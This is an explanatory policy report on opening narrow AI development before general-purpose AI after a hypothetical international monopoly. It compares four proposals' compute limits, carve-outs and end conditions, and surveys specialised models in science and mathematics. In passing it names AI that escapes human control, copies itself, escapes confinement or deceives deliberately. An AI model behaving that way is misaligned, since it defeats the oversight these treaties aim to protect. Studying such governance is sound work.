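# Opening Narrow AI Development Before General-Purpose AI After an International Monopoly

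## What would it mean to open narrow AI development first?

Opening narrow AI development first is one way governments could unwind an international monopoly on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Under the monopoly, an international consortium would develop the most capable AI systems, and its member states would forbid everyone else to do so. If the members later relaxed the ban, they could lift it first for narrow systems, which do one task or a few closely related ones, such as predicting the shape of a protein. They would lift the ban on general-purpose systems, which do many kinds of tasks, last or not at all.

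### What a consortium would reserve

Some plans for building AI across borders would let other developers continue. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Robinson, Segerie and colleagues (2025) urge a group of states that they call bridge powers to build frontier models (the most capable of their time) together. This would add a developer without removing any existing ones. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an international deal under which AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

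An exclusive consortium would clear the field. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would have a single secure facility do all advanced AI research and would outlaw such work everywhere else. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.)

The ban would apply to development, chiefly training, in which a computer adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model does well on a body of data. It need not cover the use of existing AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available, and a consortium's founders could do the same. Drafters tend to set the boundary by the amount of computation a training run uses, because large runs need many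 specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than ideas. *An international project to develop AGI*, a January 2026 note from the research organisation Forethought, includes a draft treaty that takes this approach. Members could train a model with more than a set amount of computation only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research.

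Forethought argues for a monopoly, even a short one, largely because it would give the developer more time. A developer without rivals can slow down or pause at a dangerous moment without losing a race. It can also push ahead with uses that have less military or commercial value, ban the most dangerous uses, and more easily protect its models from theft.

The monopoly would not have to be permanent. Forethought's treaty is an interim arrangement that members would replace within five years of the arrival of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. *Taking control* (2023), another paper on the consortium idea, proposes that innovation wait until world leaders and AI experts have judged it safe and beneficial, which implies that they might eventually do so.

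There would be pressure to relax the ban in any case. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that one central facility could be inefficient and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. Forethought worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects limits on computation to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, which would make the ban harder to enforce. A consortium that planned an orderly opening might keep control of the systems it most feared, whereas simply waiting could mean losing control of all of them at once.

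Opening narrow AI development first would mean deciding which systems to allow by the range of things they can do. A group of hospitals could train a very large model to read scans, while a general chatbot of the same size stayed off limits. Members could instead open development by size, gradually raising the computation limit for models of every kind, or by developer, licensing a few laboratories they trusted. They would want to start with systems whose failures they could tolerate, because an opening is hard to reverse. Once a laboratory has published a model's parameters, anyone may hold a copy, and no treaty can recall the copies.

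### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

"Releasing narrow AI" could refer to three quite different arrangements. For example, a drug company might want to train a large model to predict which molecules would damage the liver.

Suppose first that the founders never reserved narrow AI for the monopoly. The company could start work without permission on the day the treaty takes effect, so there would be nothing to open later. This kind of exception to a general ban is called a carve-out, and Hausenloy and colleagues propose one for medical imaging and fraud detection systems.

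Now suppose the founders reserved narrow AI and opened it early. At first the company's project is illegal. For some months or years only the consortium builds such models, and it can use the time to learn what they can do and whether inspectors can recognise them. Then the members open development in the proper sense by lifting the ban for that class. The company trains its own model, keeps the parameters and builds up a staff who know how to make the next one.

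Under the remaining arrangement, the consortium builds the narrow tools itself and shares only the results. The company sends in its molecules and gets back predictions, or buys a finished drug, without training anything itself. Forethought's draft includes something similar for countries outside the project that keep to its rules. They could pay for access to the models the project chose to offer, and could trade for new products that AI had developed.

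A consortium that shares only results can cut off a customer overnight, whereas a laboratory that has learned to train models keeps that knowledge. But the consortium also decides whose problems get attention, and a company working on a rare disease may wait a long time. A carve-out for narrow AI avoids the wait but requires the founders to define "narrow" at the start, before they have any experience enforcing the definition. Reserving narrow development first and opening it later gives them that experience, but companies and universities already train many narrow models, so a consortium that reserved them all would have to begin by shutting down ordinary work.

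A single plan can also combine the arrangements, which is probably how the confusion arises. MAGIC would exempt fraud detection from the ban, and the consortium would also start with its own narrow scientific tools and share the results.

### Narrow, general-purpose and autonomous systems

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes narrow AI as AI designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones. A chess program is an example. General-purpose AI can do a wide variety of tasks in different settings. The same chatbot can draft a letter, debug a program and explain a blood test. Aguirre adds that a narrow system needs retraining to take on a new task, while a general-purpose system can do many things that nobody specifically trained it to do.

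Aguirre's account of predictability gives the best reason for treating narrow and general-purpose AI differently. A chess program may play moves that no person could foresee, but it will only play chess. Someone testing a narrow system for danger therefore knows roughly which abilities to check. The range of a general-purpose system's abilities is uncertain. OpenAI's 2023 language model, GPT-4, acquired abilities that its makers had neither predicted nor intended as it learned to generate text.

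The boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI is less clear than the chess example suggests. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as narrow AI. Bengio and colleagues classify its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because people can adapt models of this type to related tasks, such as finding where small molecules bind or designing new peptides. If specialists disagree about such a well-known family of systems, a treaty would have to define "narrow."

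How far an AI system acts on its own is a separate property. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI agent" for an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. For example, when a user asks a coding agent for a new feature, it writes the program, tests it and corrects its own mistakes. Passive systems, at the other end of the scale, supply information and leave the acting to a person.

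How many tasks a system can do and how independently it acts are different things, and all four combinations exist:

| | Supplies information; a person acts | Acts with little supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A program that marks suspected tumours on a scan | A self-driving car |
| **General-purpose** | A chatbot that only answers questions | An agent that researches a problem, then writes and runs the software to solve it |

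Some of the best-known arguments for specialised AI support opening a different set of systems. Aguirre is concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He uses the term Tool AI for AI that lacks at least one of the three and that people can keep under control. He would exempt self-driving cars from the strictest legal liability because they are narrow, and he would also exempt a very capable general system if it were passive. A consortium that opened narrow AI first would allow others to develop self-driving cars but would keep passive general systems reserved. Unless the drafters added a second condition, it would also open the development of narrow systems that act autonomously in riskier settings, such as software that flies drones.

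The properties are also hard to separate in practice. Aguirre warns that greatly increasing any one of them tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely capable general system that nobody could easily make autonomous.

### How to count training computation

Since so many drafts define reserved development by computation, it helps to know how the counting works. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For the usual kind of language model, a simple approximation gives the total for a training run:

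C = 6ND

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it processes during training. A token is a small piece of data, often a word or part of one. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the factor of 6 covers two passes through the model. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, and each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP. The rule is approximate, but Zhao and Ren (2026) still use it to compare training runs in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*.

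Take a model with 100 billion parameters (10<sup>11</sup>) and 10 trillion tokens of training data (10<sup>13</sup>):

C = 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Whether that run would be legal depends on whose proposal governments adopted. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2023, and the run is six times that limit. Forethought's limit is 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about 170 times the size of the run. The two limits differ partly because models grew quickly between the dates they were proposed. In March 2025, Aguirre estimated that training models such as the GPT series, Claude and Gemini took about 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

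By this formula, training a specialised model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of, say, protein sequences would take 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, less than a thousandth of the lower limit. Under a ban based on computation alone, anyone could train such a model from the first day. Opening narrow development would therefore affect only narrow models large enough to be banned. Their number could grow, because Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower the limit over time as better methods get more out of each FLOP.

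The formula accounts for the size of the model and the quantity of data, but not the subject of the data. It therefore gives the same amount of computation for training equally large models on 10 trillion tokens of biological sequences or 10 trillion tokens of web pages. A limit on computation can separate big runs from small ones, but members who wanted to free the biological model and keep the other reserved would need another test.

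Training computation is also a weaker guide to a model's ability than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer when they answer.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

No exclusive consortium exists, and competing companies build frontier AI. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, their presidents agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in September, described bills in the United States and Britain that would ban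 superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

If governments created a consortium and then wanted to open narrow development first, they would have to determine whether anyone can draw a line between narrow and general-purpose systems that still holds after developers retrain narrow systems or combine several of them. They would also have to determine whether inspectors could enforce that line against a developer who lied about what it was training.

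## Who has proposed releasing narrow AI, and on what terms?

Nobody has published a full timetable for opening AI development in stages, with narrow systems first, but four proposals are close enough to compare. In MAGIC, the 2023 consortium plan, Hausenloy and colleagues would not restrict narrow systems, and the consortium itself would do narrow scientific work before developing general-purpose AI. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a smaller monopoly, covering only the most dangerous kinds of training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would halt large training runs but allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology. Aguirre would cap computation for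 everyone and encourage Tool AI below the cap.

Only MAGIC and MacAskill's plan involve a body with exclusive rights. The other two proposals would bar everyone, including governments, from training the largest models. They are still relevant because a rule that exempts a medical model from a general ban works in much the same way whether the ban protects a monopoly or enforces a halt.

The table sets out the main terms. The word "inferred" marks a conclusion that the proposal implies without stating.

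| Proposal | Reserved or banned | Free | Who decides | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC) | Training outside the consortium above a suggested 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Narrow systems such as medical imaging; smaller runs, some of them under national oversight | The consortium and its member states (inferred) | No date or condition; the limit would fall over time |
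| MacAskill | Runs that are above a threshold and also aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce catastrophic technologies | Everything else, including large runs for other purposes | The international project grants permission, or the law sets penalties | No date or condition |
| Scher and colleagues | All training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP; runs above 10<sup>22</sup> need approval | Training below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP; use of existing models; authorised exceptions | A technical body, subject to a veto by the United States or China | Agreement between the council's members, probably after progress on safety (inferred) |
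| Aguirre | Training above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP; running a system faster than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second | Tool AI and other systems below the caps, under national regulation | An international agency together with its member states | An agreement to raise the caps, for example once developers can prove safety |

### What each plan would reserve

For MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two thresholds for the size of training runs. Developers above the lower one would have to accept national oversight, including close monitoring and regular audits. Training above the higher one, set at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would be illegal outside the consortium. They give no figure for the lower threshold. Cloud-computing companies would do much of the enforcement, since they rent chips to almost all AI developers and already track the size of their customers' training runs.

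It is unclear whether the paper's exemption for narrow AI covers large narrow systems. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a scan-reading model with 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the size of the run worked out earlier. The hospitals could go ahead if the exemption depends on the model's purpose, but the project would be illegal if narrow systems escape the ban only because they are usually small. The second reading seems more likely, because the paper defends the exemption by describing models below the limit, which take supervised actions and which people can largely control through oversight and testing. But this is an inference, and a treaty would have to settle the question.

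Aguirre also sorts by size, with a training cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times higher. No model had used that much as of March 2025, so the cap would not have restricted any existing model. The hospitals' run would use less than a hundredth of that cap, which puts it below the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at which developers would have to report their training. A separate cap would limit the speed at which anyone could run a finished system to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, roughly the combined full speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

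The method of counting training compute matters as much as the size of the cap. Developers often make a small specialised model by training it on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. Aguirre would add the large model's training compute to the small one's total, so a tiny chemistry model would exceed the cap if the large model had exceeded it. He would also include the compute from a fine-tuned model's original training.

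MacAskill adds a test of purpose. He objects that most plans for an international project would reserve every large training run for the project, which would stop the most helpful systems along with the most dangerous. His monopoly would cover only runs that exceed a computation threshold and aim at AI that could meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or produce something potentially catastrophic, such as an engineered pathogen. He singles out AI research because he expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do all of it. Uncontrollable systems might then replace controllable ones, leaving people little time to respond.

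Under this rule, the hospitals could train their model at any size. So could a company building a general chatbot, provided that the chatbot was no real help in automating AI research. MacAskill distinguishes systems by whether their abilities are dangerous, so a general-purpose system could in principle be permitted. In practice, few capable ones might qualify, and the rule might free mostly narrow systems. AI research involves a great deal of programming, and Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies already said AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code.

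The note gives no number for the threshold, which would be high enough to affect only a handful of developers. MacAskill would like to see superhuman narrow systems for work such as forecasting and policy analysis before more general or more dangerous AI arrives. Governments could encourage them with grants and prizes, by promising in advance to buy them, or by building them within the international project. Of the four proposals, this one most clearly states narrow-first development as a goal for the wider world, but it relies on money to produce the sequence and sets no legal stages.

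Scher and colleagues propose the strictest terms. Anyone could train a model with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which is about what sixteen H100s, costing around $500,000 in total in 2025, can perform in a week. Developers would need approval to use between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and training with more than that would be illegal.

Most of today's specialised scientific models would probably fit under the lower limit. Aguirre puts AlphaFold at about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation, which would be in the region of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. But a developer would not have to grow much to need permission. By the formula given earlier, a specialised model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of data takes 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP:

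C = 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>12</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

Scher and colleagues' ban starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same threshold as MAGIC's, but the two are not equally strict. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in late 2025 could do roughly what took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2023. MAGIC would lower its limit as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues would also try to stop the improvement, by restricting research on better ways to train general-purpose AI and on more efficient chips.

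Under those research restrictions, the draft describes work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general abilities. The treaty could therefore encourage a drug company's research but forbid the company to train the large model that the research called for. The company could either apply for an exception or specialise an older general-purpose model. The draft sets a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained above the main limit, and many were freely available to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using these models, and aim only to prevent large modifications.

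### Who could let a narrow system through

The draft treaty has the most developed procedure for exceptions. A Coalition Technical Body, the expert staff who would run the agreement day to day, could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considered safe. It could either allow a run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP under its supervision, which is what the hospitals would need, or create a presumption that inspectors would approve a run between the two limits.

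The test is whether an activity is safe, and applicants would not have to show that their system is narrow. Self-driving cars qualify even though they act on their own. A general-purpose system could also qualify if the director-general considered the activity safe, which would extend the carve-outs well beyond narrow AI.

An earlier version of the treaty required a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, the states that would govern the agreement, to approve an exception. A large enough council could therefore have outvoted a single objector. The November 2025 draft lets the technical body grant exceptions without a vote, but any council member can veto them. The council would start with only the United States and China, so either could block an exception that seemed likely to help the other's companies, even if the system were harmless.

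The later draft is also stricter about runs between the two limits. The earlier version let a developer go ahead if the international agency had not replied within 30 days, unless the agency asked for more time. Scher and colleagues now require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility. The developer would have to hand over its code, give officials supervised access to its data, and use only techniques on an approved list. The *Summary* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in May 2026 keeps the same limits and still allows specialised runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes.

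A series of these carve-outs would come closer to staged opening than anything else in the four proposals. The technical body could allow medical models one year and materials models the next, monitoring how developers used each permission. This is an inference, because Scher and colleagues present carve-outs as exceptions to a lasting ban and do not suggest an order for granting them.

MacAskill offers two ways his smaller monopoly could work. In the first, a company needs the international project's permission for any run above the threshold. The project grants it if the company is trustworthy, accepts oversight and agrees not to try to make AI meaningfully better at automating AI research. In the second, companies don't need permission, but it is illegal to use more than the threshold to make a system that meaningfully improves that automation. MacAskill considers the first option more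 restrictive and the second riskier.

The choice also affects who bears the consequences when a model has abilities its developer didn't intend. A company might train a large model to do mathematics and then discover that it is very good at AI research. Under the permission system, the company could point to its approval and to the supervisors who watched the run, whereas the prohibition would make it guilty of breaking the law by making the model, regardless of its intent. However, a new company with no record might struggle to win the project's trust under the permission system, while the prohibition would let it start work on the same terms as everyone else.

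MacAskill argues that either version is enforceable because very few companies can afford such large runs. The project could test a model's abilities at regular intervals during training, or require the company to employ some of the project's supervisors. A company that cheated would risk detection, whistleblowers, the loss of its right to train models, and prison for those responsible. It could instead make good money from AI that did not do AI research. He compares the rule to the law against financial fraud, which works even though no statute can specify every circumstance that counts as fraud. He also uses this comparison to address the worry, raised by a reader in a comment on the note, that it would be hard to draw a bright line around AI that can do AI research.

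The comparison works for deterrence, since large companies with a lot to lose avoid conduct that a court might call fraud, even when the boundary is vague. But a fraud case comes after the event, when a court can still order the culprit to repay the money. If a company has already published a dangerous model's parameters, a conviction will not get them back. The comparison therefore suits the permission version better, because supervisors could step in before the model was finished.

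MacAskill concedes that the rules might fail to cover some dangerous ability, and that other people might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one, for example by fine-tuning it. He accepts that these problems may prove too difficult to solve. Even so, he thinks the benefits of helpful AI, including help in managing the dangers, could be worth slightly more danger.

The company that trained a model may have obeyed every rule, and someone else may then fine-tune it using very little computation. If officials counted only the fine-tuning run, it would fall below the threshold and outside the monopoly. Aguirre's method of counting would close this gap in the rules by including the computation used to train the original model, but someone would still have to find whoever did the fine-tuning.

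Aguirre provides no route for an individual system to exceed the cap, so the ban would cover even a model that only read scans. His plan would begin with the United States asking companies to stop any run that might pass the cap, and negotiating with other countries to do the same. An international agency would later agree limits with its member states, which would write them into law. Below the cap, national authorities would regulate systems according to how autonomous, general and capable they were, and narrow ones would face lighter rules.

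Hausenloy and colleagues leave the question open and say they do not address the specific rules a ban would need. They mention that the consortium might run a "compute bank", which would lend computing power remotely and monitor its use. The hospitals might train their model there if the consortium's members were willing to let a borrower exceed the limit.

### When the restrictions would end

MAGIC puts narrow AI before general-purpose AI, but only in the consortium's own research. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first products to be scientific breakthroughs like those AlphaFold made possible, perhaps in cancer or ageing. The consortium would check that the results were safe before releasing them to members. Once it had automated research in narrow fields, it could move on to powerful general-purpose AI if its existing systems seemed safe enough.

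The paper proposes that the consortium's early programme include both narrow science and experiments with general models at about the level of GPT-4. Researchers would look for designs that are easier to understand and keep within bounds, and would build more capable models only after proving the current ones safe.

MAGIC would open development to outsiders only if its members added a step, such as lifting the ban on a class of narrow systems once the consortium had built some safely. Hausenloy and colleagues do not propose this, and they are cautious about sharing methods. The consortium might find techniques that get the same ability from a smaller model, and other people could use those techniques to make the largest models much more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore have officials vet the research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

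Scher and colleagues go further in describing what would have to change before a ban ended. They suggest that the conditions might include:

- a strong field of research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), with a record of solving problems over several years
- established agreement among experts that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
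- a cautious AI development project under global monitoring.

Leaders might add conditions about unemployment, concentrated power and other problems. The halt could last for decades. The draft has no expiry date, and every Executive Council member would have to agree to any change to its main text, although a conference would review the draft every three years.

These are conditions for ending the restrictions in general. They would make little sense as a test for a model that reads scans, since its safety does not depend on whether anyone can align a superintelligence. A plan to open narrow development first would need separate, easier conditions for narrow systems, and none of the four proposals includes any. This draft also puts the joint global project near the end, where it would help to show that the world was ready to relax the ban, whereas MAGIC introduces the consortium and the ban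 together.

Aguirre would let the international agency raise the caps if that seemed safe, perhaps once developers could prove mathematically that a system would behave safely. The agency could also lower them as better methods got more out of each FLOP. Either change would apply to all models, so a higher cap would allow larger scan readers and larger chatbots at the same time.

The newer proposals, from 2026, address timing more than which systems should be released first. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that how such an agreement would end has received little attention. He looked at earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set specific conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly covered what would happen if a single state wanted to leave.

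Finke recommends an initial period of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He pictures the relaxation as gradual increases in the computation limit for models of every kind.

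He also expects people to game the conditions. Companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the wording regardless of its purpose, and others might try to keep the restrictions after they had stopped being useful. If the end date were fixed, developers who were confident of it could spend the last years preparing to develop AI rapidly once the restrictions ended. Opening development by type of system would allow the same tactics. If members announced that scientific models would be legal in three years, companies could use that time to make their projects look scientific.

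Plans from the campaign group ControlAI and its staff tend to favour long restrictions. *Taking control*, which shares an author with MAGIC, combines the consortium with a global cap on computation. *A Narrow Path*, a later ControlAI plan, is meant to last at least 20 years. Aguirre describes it as having one international body do all frontier development, under categorical prohibitions. He endorses it but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

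### Lists of what is allowed and lists of what is forbidden

A government can list the AI systems it permits and ban the rest, or list the ones it bans and permit the rest. The two rules can treat known systems the same way, but a system that the list's writers didn't foresee is illegal by default under the first rule and legal by default under the second.

Scher and colleagues rely heavily on lists of what is allowed. Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers may use only approved techniques, and above 10<sup>24</sup> they also need a carve-out. The draft also puts the burden of proof on the developer by treating anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence. MacAskill's prohibition is closer to a list of what is forbidden. Aguirre suggests a short list of forbidden systems alongside his caps, including systems that copy themselves, systems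 designed to escape confinement, and deliberately deceptive systems.

Suppose a company finds a new way to train an enormous model on records from laboratory robots, the model designs industrial catalysts, and the training run exceeds the limit in all four plans. Aguirre's cap would make the project illegal however useful it might be, and so would MAGIC if its exemption depends on size. Under the draft treaty, the company would have to wait until officials approved both the new technique and a carve-out for the project. Under MacAskill's prohibition, it could start immediately. If the model is harmless, the strict rules would only have delayed better catalysts.

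If the model also turned out to be good at designing nerve agents, waiting for approval would have given officials a chance to discover this before training began. A list of forbidden abilities would help only if it included this one and someone noticed the ability in time. MacAskill's general description of the monopoly would cover the case, since it extends to catastrophic technologies. But his descriptions of the two versions mention only the automation of AI research, so neither version, read literally, would forbid the model. That is presumably an oversight in an informal note, but it shows how easily a list of dangers can omit one.

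Allowed lists can also let dangerous systems through, especially if the entries are broad. Someone who lists "medical technology" may be thinking of software that reads scans, but the category also includes models that design viruses to carry genes into human cells. To avoid such surprises, officials would have to approve narrower categories or review each project separately, and either would make the queue longer.

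Finke sees an attraction in banning dangerous abilities directly. A rule that banned only systems able to do things like copy themselves or carry out serious cyberattacks without help might never need to be relaxed, because harmless narrow development would have been legal all along. But nobody knows how to specify ability limits that would withstand attempts to get around them. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate by ability, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Officials can at least check the planned amount of computation and the proposed technique in advance.

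The same choice arises for running existing models. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime based on the draft treaty, in which people could keep using today's systems. If someone created a catastrophically dangerous model, authorities would have to monitor use as well. They could look for forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons, or check that chips ran only approved models. Looking for forbidden work would leave people free to run any model for other purposes, but the monitor would have to recognise dangerous requests. With a list of approved models, the monitor would mainly need to identify the model.

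A growing list of what is allowed would be the natural starting point for a consortium that wanted to open narrow development in stages. Members could stop adding entries if something went wrong. As the list got longer, it would become harder to maintain, and members might eventually prefer to allow everything except a few kinds of general-purpose system. None of the four proposals describes that switch, which would be a bigger step than any single addition to the list because a system nobody had foreseen would then be legal until someone objected.

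## What would people gain from narrow AI, and what would they go without?

Aguirre thinks people could get most of what they want from AI without AGI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that "we may lose surprisingly little". He argues that current systems are powerful and that people have barely started to use them. Some of the best, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow and fairly small. He says the world already has plenty of biologists and chemists, and he would rather give them better tools than build "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses".

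People would lose more than this if only narrow development were opened, because the consortium would keep for itself the general-purpose systems that Aguirre counts as Tool AI. Outsiders could still use some general AI. The consortium could sell them answers from its own models, and under a treaty like Scher and colleagues' they could keep using existing models. But they would go without the newer general models that they or their competitors would otherwise have trained.

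### Fields where specialised models do well

Predicting protein structure is the kind of case Aguirre describes. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of a protein's backbone atoms with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms (Jumper et al., *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021). AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that biologists had measured in the laboratory and from the sequences of related proteins, without help from a general model. A chatbot that needs the structure of a new protein would normally run a program of this type.

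Specialised models also design proteins. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, Watson and colleagues (2023) retrained a specialised structure predictor to design proteins. They used it to design proteins that would stick to one of five chosen targets, and 19% of the designs worked in the laboratory. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported a 16% success rate for antibodies, which are harder to design, after testing at most 20 designs against each of 52 targets.

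Weather forecasters would lose even less. Google DeepMind's GenCast, described in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2024), beat the leading conventional forecast on 97.2% of 1,320 measures and produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. These models get their training data and the starting conditions for each forecast from conventional weather simulation, which a ban on general-purpose AI would not affect.

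Specialised models in materials science produce many candidates, but their value is harder to judge. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant and colleagues (2023) used models trained on quantum-mechanical calculations to predict 381,000 new stable crystals. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Microsoft's MatterGen can design materials for a chosen property. In a study published in 2025, its developers asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, had one of the designs made, and measured 169. Someone still has to make and test each material, and a general system that could plan and interpret experiments might help more with that than a better list of candidates would.

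In medicine, a large randomised trial provides strong evidence that specialised software can help read scans. The Swedish MASAI trial compared ordinary breast screening with screening in which an AI sorted about 53,000 women's mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers, while radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The final results, in January 2026, showed that slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI-supported group, 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76.

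Diagnosing a patient from scratch is a different job, and a general model did better at it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) used 304 difficult published cases. The system started with only a short summary of each case and had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. A Microsoft program built around o3, a general language model from OpenAI, diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly. Experienced doctors averaged 20%, but they had to work without colleagues or reference books, and the cases were much stranger than those most doctors see in a week. Today's general models are considerably stronger than o3.

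Specialised models seem to do best when there is plenty of data in one format and everyone agrees what the output should be, as in reading mammograms or forecasting the weather. Diagnosing a patient who has been tired for six months is a poorer fit, because much of the skill lies in choosing what to find out next. A hospital with only narrow tools would still need a doctor to make those choices, as it does now.

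### Mathematics

Until recently, mathematics looked like a good field for specialised systems because a computer can check the answers. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician can write a proof precisely enough for software to verify every step. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, searched for proofs in Lean and learned from the ones the software verified. In 2024, it and a companion program for geometry scored 28 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. That was one point short of a gold medal, and some problems took the system up to three days.

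Even AlphaProof relied on a general model. Hubert and colleagues explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) that its developers used a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements for it to practice on. General models overtook AlphaProof in 2025, when OpenAI reached a gold-medal score with what Scientific American describes as a general-purpose reasoning model. That model wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

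The results from 2026 are much more significant. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, the company published solutions to ten problems whose main results had not advanced in at least a decade. In September, it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem together.

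*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given its model came out at once in October. Of the 372, 63% were solved in full and another 27% in special cases. Later that month OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain computing problems are (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). In November it settled what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*).

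Other companies' models can do this too. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's general model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians have checked it with several programs (Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, sees major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics.

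The OpenAI model behind the May result was plainly general-purpose. OpenAI says the proof came from "a new general-purpose reasoning model", which it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the same account. The August solutions came from an early version of Astra, which OpenAI described at the time as its next major model (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*) and has since released as part of its general GPT-6 line.

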